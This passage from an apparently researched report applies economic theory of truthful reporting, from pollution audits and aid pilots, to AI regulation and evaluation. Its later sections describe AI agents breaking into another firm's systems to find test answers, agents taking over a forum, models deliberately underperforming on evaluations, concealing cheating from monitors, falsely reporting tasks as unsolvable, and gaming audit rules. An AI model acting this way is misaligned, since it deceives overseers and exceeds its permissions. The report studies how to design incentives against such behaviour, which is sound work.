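| Auditors' readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
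| Extra readings that auditors put within the limit, compared with back-checks | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of particulate readings were above the limit, while back-checks found that 59 percent were. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the reformed rules. This is strong evidence that the incentives changed auditors' behavior rather than attracted more honest auditors.

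The plants in the reformed system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The dirtiest plants had reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them and had cut off the water or power of about a tenth of all the plants in the year before the experiment.

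We cannot tell from the experiment which part of the reform mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, because a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors known for leniency would still win business if plants chose their own. They find signs that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further in the second year, but they did not randomize this pay separately. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the whole reform than for rewarding confirmed reports alone. About three in ten plants failed to submit an audit each year under either system, so the reform improved the reports that were submitted but did not get more plants to submit them.

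More checking was less effective when it had few consequences. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), an evaluation report on the same project, describes a second experiment that doubled government inspections from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues think the effect was weak because several steps still separate an inspection from a penalty.

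### Rewarding taxpayers and going easy on confessions

Field evidence on rewards alone is thinner. *Public good provision and property tax compliance* (Carrillo, Castro and Scartascini, 2021) studies an Argentine city that held a lottery among more than 72,000 people who had paid their property tax. The city publicly recognized 400 winners and promised each a new sidewalk. Recognition improved later payment only briefly, while the finished sidewalk had a large and lasting effect. This fits Henderson's finding that a reward has to be substantial. But the city already knew what each owner owed, so the lottery rewarded payment, not truthful disclosure of private information. The sidewalk may also have worked by showing people what their taxes could buy.

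*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examines US firms that reported their own environmental violations. Regulators then inspected these firms less, which could have encouraged them to pollute more, but their compliance and environmental performance improved. This supports treating honest admissions leniently, as long as the firm also commits to policing itself. The evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment because the firms chose whether to confess, and those that did may already have been planning to improve.

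### Pilots that mislead without a lie

A pilot evaluation can mislead a funder deciding whether to scale up, even if the charity reports honestly. Shenoy and Lybbert, in *Implementer Identity Effects in Program Evaluation*, studied a two-year programme in the Indian state of Bihar in which four local NGOs helped farmers to grow pulses. Afterwards, farmers stated how many seeds they would buy at various prices and then could buy them at one of those prices. In half of the sessions, the researchers said they were evaluating the NGO's work, and in the rest they said they were doing a general study of pulse farming.

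Bad weather had given the programme a poor reputation, and mentioning the evaluation lowered demand for seeds by nearly 10 percent overall. But it raised demand by 20 to 25 percent among farmers who said they had benefited from the programme. The programme's measured effect on demand was negative, but 66 percent smaller when farmers knew the NGO was being evaluated. Shenoy and Lybbert attribute this to farmers returning a favour or hoping for more help.

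The NGOs did not misreport anything here, but the result matters for deliberate misreporting because a funder's audit may rely on asking or observing the same beneficiaries, whose loyalty could help a false claim pass. In the running example with no fine and u = v = 1, suppose audits clear a fifth of lies because beneficiaries are loyal. The funder then has to expand 60 percent of admitted failures instead of half, and its earnings fall from 0.8 to 0.2. Evaluators can reduce this risk by not telling participants whose work is being judged.

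An accurate pilot can also predict the expansion badly. *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, a preliminary paper by Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023), follows a programme in Bangladesh that lent poor rural households money to send someone away to work during the hungry season before the harvest. In two pilots covering about 7,000 households, the offer of a loan raised the share of households that sent a migrant by 25 to 40 percentage points. When the programme grew to more than 150,000 households a year, the effect was at most 12 points, and it was zero in the districts that had not been in the pilots.

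Mitchell and colleagues trace much of the decline to the loan officers. Their employer judged them by the number of loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to were those who planned to migrate anyway. Only slightly more than half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one. Among households willing to take a loan, officers reached out nearly twice as intensively to those who would have migrated without one as to those who needed one to migrate. Mitchell and colleagues find no sign that migrants crowded one another out, and changes in the population do not explain the decline either.

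This account involves no false reports. An officer who said he had made a hundred loans had made them, and an audit would have confirmed it. But the employer rewarded a number that didn't measure what the programme was for. Rules that reward truthful reports cannot correct this, and some make it much easier for the funder to lose money as a result. If the funder in the running example expands half of admitted failures to keep charities honest, it starts losing money once the gain from a good project falls from 10 to below 8. A funder that expands only confirmed projects loses money only if the gain falls below 1.

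## What does this imply for AI developers and the systems they evaluate?

An AI developer is the agent when it tells a regulator how safe its models are, and the principal when it tests one of its own AI systems and decides how much to let that system do. The two cases need separate treatment because a company can read a rule and weigh a fine, while an AI system's behavior comes from training.

### Developers who report to a regulator

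Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report on safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets similar duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million but allows only 72 hours for incident reports (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

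| In the running example | In the state laws |
|---|---|
| The charity's report | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Audit | Annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028, none required in California or New York |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for a first violation in New York |
| Scale-up decision | No state approval needed for a release in California, though customers, investors and insurers may react |

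For a developer that New York's law covers, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Suppose a developer has had an incident and would lose L million dollars if it became known, through lost customers and delayed launches. Reporting the incident costs L. Staying silent costs L plus a fine of 1 if the incident comes out anyway, which happens with probability p. The developer does better to report only if

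L ≤ p(L + 1).

p must be at least 90 percent if L is 9, and at least 99 percent if L is 99. So when an incident would seriously hurt the business, the developer loses more by reporting it honestly than by staying silent, unless it is almost sure of being found out.

SB 53 lowers the cost of reporting by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. If this confidentiality cut the cost of a report to 2 while discovery still cost 9 plus the fine, the developer would report as long as p was at least 20 percent. The law also protects whistleblowers, which raises p. But a report should still cost something, so that the developer has a reason to prevent incidents, just as the charity needed a reason to make its pilot succeed.

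Two features of SB 53 discourage candour. It penalizes a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. The 15-day reporting deadline also runs from the discovery of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models less closely will have less to report. Coors, by contrast, did carry out its own investigation, which exposed it to fines.

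The law's incident categories are also narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Hochberg (2026) argues in *Fixed or just hidden?* that existing reporting duties may not consistently capture near misses, or failures that later training has concealed.

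Hochberg describes an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. If nobody was hurt, such a break-in would fall outside the categories that require injury. OpenAI realized the intruders were its own agents only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. It then published a technical report, paused training and postponed its largest planned training run, at a cost it called significant. In a separate case, the press revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, and the company's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. Two cases are too few to show how often developers stay silent. But he cites a 2000 review that estimated that 50 to 96 percent of adverse events in medicine went unreported, so underreporting would not be unusual.

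### What outside audits could add

Independent audits would make false reports more likely to be discovered. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts with access to confidential information check developers' claims about safety and security. They define four assurance levels, which differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's word. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all developers of frontier models. The second is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but they say the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

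In the terms of the running example, today's audits would often clear a lie, which weakens the deterrent effect of any fine.

The proposal also addresses a problem that the Gujarat experiment exposed: auditors depended on the plants they audited. Brundage and colleagues want to stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want an oversight body to inspect the auditors, for instance by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which resembles Gujarat's back-checks.

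Most of the proposed incentives for developers reward a confirmed report. Governments could require audits before buying AI services for health or defence, and clearer insurance rules would give businesses a financial reason to prefer audited models. These measures help developers whose models are safe but do little for one that has found a danger and is deciding whether to admit it. The proposed safe harbours protect auditors and researchers, who may fear lawsuits or the loss of their accounts if they publish critical findings, but would not reduce what a developer loses by reporting a danger in its own model. A regulator that wants such reports would have to reduce the penalty for developers that disclose promptly, as Kaplow and Shavell propose for confessions.

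### A formal model of entry into the market

In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), Singh, Rodemann and colleagues ask when a regulator can keep unsafe providers out of the market without driving out compliant ones. The regulator sees only how a provider's model performs on tests. It charges every provider an entry fee and offers a menu of licences, each of which sets a maximum price that depends on the model's test results. A provider enters if it expects to earn more than the fee under at least one licence.

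A regulator can design licences that only compliant providers find profitable if and only if the set of failing test-result distributions is closed and convex. Closed means the set includes its boundary, and convex means any random mixture of failing models also fails.

Suppose a provider must answer more than 80 percent of questions correctly in each of two subjects. One model scores 100 and 70, and another scores 70 and 100, so both fail. A provider that picks one of the two at random for each question averages 85 in both subjects, so it complies. Its expected earnings from any licence are the average of what the two models would earn. So if no licence is profitable for either model, none is profitable for the mixture, even though it complies.

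The regulator must therefore either admit a failing model or exclude the mixture. Excluding the mixture would also exclude a single model that scores 85 in both subjects, because their results look the same. To keep every failing provider out, the regulator would have to require the two scores to total more than 180. The same difficulty arises with many checklists that require a provider to pass every item, even if the regulator could enforce each item separately.

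The theorem assumes that providers maximize expected profit, know how their models will perform and do not affect one another's results. Developers that compete may affect one another's results. The profit assumption is doubtful for developers that will accept years of losses to gain a lead, and Brundage and colleagues similarly doubt that market discipline will be enough in an industry where profits may be years away. The theorem also assumes that test results are a fair sample of how the service behaves in use, which is a problem if an AI system can perform badly on purpose.

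### What a developer can learn from an evaluation

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies a developer that does not know what an AI system can do or what it is inclined to do. The system can hide a capability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot fake one, because it cannot pass a test that is beyond it. The charity in the running example, by contrast, could say "good" whatever the quality of its project.

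In the main example, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and only the AI system sees it. The developer wants the system to choose this number, but the system aims higher by a fixed amount, called its bias. More capable systems can reach higher numbers. After testing the system, the developer sets an upper limit on its actions, such as a spending limit. The loss from an error is the square of its size. If the developer knew the bias, it would set the limit at 1 minus the bias, unless the system could not reach that high.

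A system with an upward bias prefers a higher limit, and it can get the limit meant for any weaker system by underperforming. It has no reason to underperform as long as a higher test score never leads to a lower limit. Whether this restriction is acceptable to the developer depends on how bias varies with capability.

Suppose a weak system can reach 0.8 and a strong one can reach 1, and the two are equally likely. One has a bias of 0.1 and the other a bias of 0.4. If the developer sets one limit for both without testing, the best limit is about 0.71.

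| | Strong system more biased | Strong system less biased |
|---|---|---|
| Best limit for the weak system, if known | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Best limit for the strong system, if known | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average loss with one limit for both | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| Average loss with an evaluation | 0.047 | 0.042 |
| Average loss if the developer knew both traits | 0.042 | 0.042 |

When the strong system is less biased, the evaluation works perfectly. The weak system would like the limit of 0.9 but cannot pass the test for it, and the strong system would do worse by posing as weak. When the strong system is more biased, the developer would like to restrict it more tightly, but it would then fail the test on purpose to get the weak system's limit of 0.8. The developer can do no better than set the same limit for both, so it gains nothing from the evaluation.

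Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. If bias rises and then falls as capability increases, the best rule treats some systems of intermediate capability alike and gives the most capable ones more freedom. They assume that the developer knows how bias changes with capability. In practice, this is one of the main things a developer would want to learn from an evaluation, and the theory doesn't show how to learn it from a score that the system can lower at will.

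Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, calculates how far a system would lower its score. The system in his model values future deployment, and a high score on a test of capability makes deployment less likely. Underperforming also has a cost, equal to half the square of the shortfall. When the score stays above zero, the best shortfall is

δBων,

where B is the value of future deployment, δ is the weight the system puts on the future, ω is the chance that the developer uses the score, and ν is how much each point of a score that it uses lowers the chance of deployment.

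Suppose δB is 1, ν is 0.5 and the system can score 0.8. If the developer uses the score a fifth of the time, the system scores 0.7, and if the developer always uses it, the system scores 0.3. The test is equally accurate in both cases. The system deliberately underperforms more when deployment depends more on its score, and the score is least informative about raw performance when the developer relies on it most. In this simple model the shortfall is the same for every system that scores above zero, so a developer that knew all the numbers that determine it could add it back. A real developer does not know how much its system values deployment, or whether it values it at all.

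Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. They also quote policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that require stronger safeguards as measured capability rises. Such a policy gives a system a reason to underperform only if it would have less freedom under the stronger safeguards than after a lower score.

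### Paying for the admission that a task is unsolvable

A developer also has to judge a system's work during training. Some training tasks have no honest solution, perhaps because of a faulty test, and a system that always tries to earn the reward may cheat on them. In the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An honest report that a task is unsolvable corresponds to the charity's admission of failure.

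Hochberg models a system that earns a reward of 1 for a task that looks complete. On each task it can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is unsolvable. A monitor detects open cheating with probability D and concealed cheating with the lower probability d, and detected cheating earns nothing. Honest work costs e, cheating costs k, and concealing it costs a further c. The system assigns probability w to the task being unsolvable. The developer gives a reward of r for a report that the task is unsolvable, but checks a share s of these reports and withholds the reward if the task turns out to be solvable.

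| Action | Average payoff | With illustrative numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | (1 − w)(1 − e) | 0.95(1 − w) |
| Cheat openly | 1 − D − k | 0.09 |
| Cheat in a concealed way | 1 − d − c − k | 0.87 |
| Report the task as unsolvable | r[1 − s(1 − w)] | 1 − s(1 − w) |

Hochberg's illustrative numbers are D = 0.9, d = 0.1, e = 0.05, k = 0.01, c = 0.02 and r = 1.

Before any penalty, cheating openly pays 0.99, so it beats honest work on every task. The penalty lowers this to 0.09, but it makes concealed cheating pay more than open cheating whenever

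D − d > c.

If the developer does not pay for reports, concealed cheating then also beats honest work whenever

1 − d − c − k > (1 − w)(1 − e).

With these numbers, this happens once the system thinks there is more than about an 8 percent chance the task is unsolvable. The penalty restores honest work on tasks the system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces cheating the monitor usually catches with cheating the monitor usually misses. The monitor would have to catch more than 97 percent of concealed cases to remove all cheating from tasks the system knows are unsolvable.

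A larger fine is a poor substitute for a better monitor. It widens the gap between open and concealed cheating, but to make concealed cheating unprofitable on unsolvable tasks, it must exceed 8.7 times the reward, or 17.4 times if the monitor also wrongly flags 5 percent of honest work. No fine is large enough if the monitor flags honest work at least as often as concealed cheating.

Paying for reports can displace concealed cheating, because a report is the better choice when

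r[1 − s(1 − w)] > 1 − d − c − k.

The share of reports that the developer checks then matters in two ways.

| Share of reports checked | Works honestly if w is | Conceals cheating if w is | Reports "unsolvable" if w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | never | never | at any level |
| 10% | below 0.05 | never | above 0.05 |
| 14% | below 0.08 | never | above 0.08 |
| 20% | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.35 | above 0.35 |
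| 100% | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.87 | above 0.87 |

With no checks, falsely reporting a task as unsolvable earns the system a reward of r = 1, while honest work earns at most 1 − e = 0.95 after subtracting the effort e. The system therefore reports every task as unsolvable, including those it has identified as solvable. To prevent this, the developer must check more than 1 − (1 − e)/r of these reports, which is 5 percent here. If e were 0.10, the developer would have to check more than 10 percent.

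But checking more reports is not always better, because the developer cannot tell from a check whether a wrong report was a lie or an honest mistake, and so penalizes both. If the developer checks every report, a system that sees an even chance that a task is unsolvable expects a reward of 0.87 from concealed cheating, compared with 0.5 from reporting the task as unsolvable and 0.475 from honest work. In this example, the developer does best by checking about 14 percent of reports. Even then, the system gives up on every task that it thinks has more than an 8 percent chance of being unsolvable, including many it could have solved. The developer also needs to know how much concealed cheating its monitor misses to calculate the best percentage to check.

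A safer approach is to remove the reward for cheating, for instance by repairing a faulty test. Cheating then brings less reward than honest work at any level of doubt, and hiding it has no advantage. But developers can repair only the faults they find, so this method too may leave in place the cheating that monitors miss.

OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. Hochberg reports that OpenAI is expanding its graders so that a model earns reward for recognizing that a task is faulty, asking for clarification, or stopping without doing harm. It also leaves rewards unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample, because penalizing flagged samples could teach the model to hide its misalignment.

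Hochberg's conditions are exact within his model, but nobody has tested them by training a large language model. He also reanalyzed 266 published training runs in which researchers penalized language models that a detector scored as deceptive. The runs rewarded code that passed a visible test and withheld other tests. The pass rate on the visible test exceeded the pass rate on all the tests by more than 30 percentage points in 46 of the 86 runs with the lowest penalty and 13 of the 90 runs with the highest. Heavier penalties went with fewer bad outcomes in these experiments, so the danger identified in Hochberg's model is possible but is not a general effect of penalties.

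### Which reports should the developer audit?

A developer that can check only some of a system's statements might concentrate on the ones that look most important. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how this can backfire. They ask a language model to answer a question and then rate how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To check a rating, they change that part of the input a few times and measure how often the answer changes. The model loses points equal to the squared difference between its rating and this measured frequency.

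If the developer audits parts of the input in proportion to their ratings, a model that rates everything at zero avoids all audits and loses nothing. An honest model loses points because each audit uses only a few trials, so the result is noisy. Suppose two parts each change the answer half the time, and the developer audits one of them with three trials. An honest rating of 0.5 then loses 0.083 points on average.

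Adding a bonus for each audited part that the model rated above zero leads it to exaggerate instead. This bonus differs from Border and Sobel's refund because the model gets it whether or not the audit confirms the rating.

The remedy is to choose some audits without regard to the ratings. In the two-part example, honest ratings are better for the agent than rating everything at zero once more than a quarter of the audits are random. Zhang and colleagues used measured effects from four sets of questions to simulate an agent that always picks its best report. When audits followed the ratings, the agent rated 63 percent of the parts truthfully and set the rest to zero. It rated about 98 percent truthfully when a tenth of the audits were random, and 100 percent truthfully when all audits were independent of the ratings. The number of audits stays the same, so the change adds no cost.

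Five language models then chose between an honest report and several distorted ones. When the prompt showed the expected payoff of each option, the models overwhelmingly rated everything at zero under proportional audits and reported honestly under independent ones. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the audit rule, they adapted much less and chose the honest report far less often. The first result is weak evidence of strategic behavior, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest payoff. The second suggests that these models did not reliably work out the incentives on their own. In repeated rounds with feedback on their scores, they shifted in the predicted direction, but less sharply.

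### Training the auditor as well

When the auditor is also an AI system that learns from rewards, the problem becomes an inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a solver that may give a persuasive wrong answer and an auditor that chooses whether to check it. In equilibrium, the probability that the auditor checks is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between its reward for good behavior and its penalty for bad behavior. Doubling this gap halves the audit rate but doesn't change how often the solver misbehaves, as in Tsebelis's paradox of penalties.

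As a remedy, they keep adjusting both sets of rewards during training. A separate program tries eight combinations of rewards and penalties and increasingly uses those that produce the best results for the principal. In their test, the solver either writes code or abstains, and the auditor either writes a check that it predicts the code will fail or lets the code pass.

The solver's wrong answers fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent of all samples. With fixed rewards, or with the solver trained alone, they ended at about 60 to 62 percent. These results come from one training run per method on a small model, so luck could account for part of the difference.

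Some of the improvement came from abstaining more. On 400 new programming tasks, the solver gave wrong answers 57 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent under a simple fixed reward, but it also solved fewer tasks. It did worse than the original model on the principal's own scale of values. In another test, Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver without an auditor and rewarded it for abstaining. It abstained almost every time, which illustrates the risk of false "unsolvable" reports.

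### Where an AI system differs from a human agent

The theory in this report assumes that an agent compares payoffs and chooses the best. An AI system in training may never do this. Agarwal and colleagues say that a system has an incentive towards a behavior only when training makes that behavior more likely, whether or not the system reasons about rewards. Bergemann and colleagues allow a similar reading, in which an AI system's preferences are just shorthand for consistent choices. If its choices are inconsistent, the theory's calculations mostly don't apply to it.

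The truth-telling condition is also less reliable for a system in training. A charity that learns it would gain more by being honest can become honest at once, but training can reinforce only what a system already tries from time to time. Hochberg simulated a small neural network for which reporting unsolvable tasks had the highest payoff. When he introduced the penalty for cheating and the reward for reports together, concealed cheating still prevailed in 50 of 100 runs, because the network had largely stopped making reports before it could learn that they were rewarded. When he introduced the reward first, reporting prevailed in 98 of 100 runs. The order would not matter to an agent that simply compared the payoffs.

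Limits on rewards and punishments matter less for AI systems. A charity cannot pay a fine larger than its wealth, but a developer can raise a training reward or penalty at no monetary cost. Bergemann and colleagues use this to show that a developer could in theory get several AI agents to produce any outcome physically possible for them, provided that each agent's beliefs about the others vary with its type. This requires detailed beliefs, which current systems may lack. Raising rewards also does not help a developer that cannot tell good behavior from bad.

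Training also differs from a fine in that it changes the agent itself. A fined charity still wants the expansion, whereas a penalty in training also changes how the system behaves on other tasks, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend.

A developer may find it easier than the funder to commit to an audit rate, because it can write the rate into its training program so that no one has to decide each time whether an audit is worthwhile. The developer loses this advantage if the auditor is itself a system that learns when auditing is worthwhile. Experiments with people are a poor guide to how AI systems respond to rewards and fines, because many people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them, and a developer cannot assume that its system will do the same.
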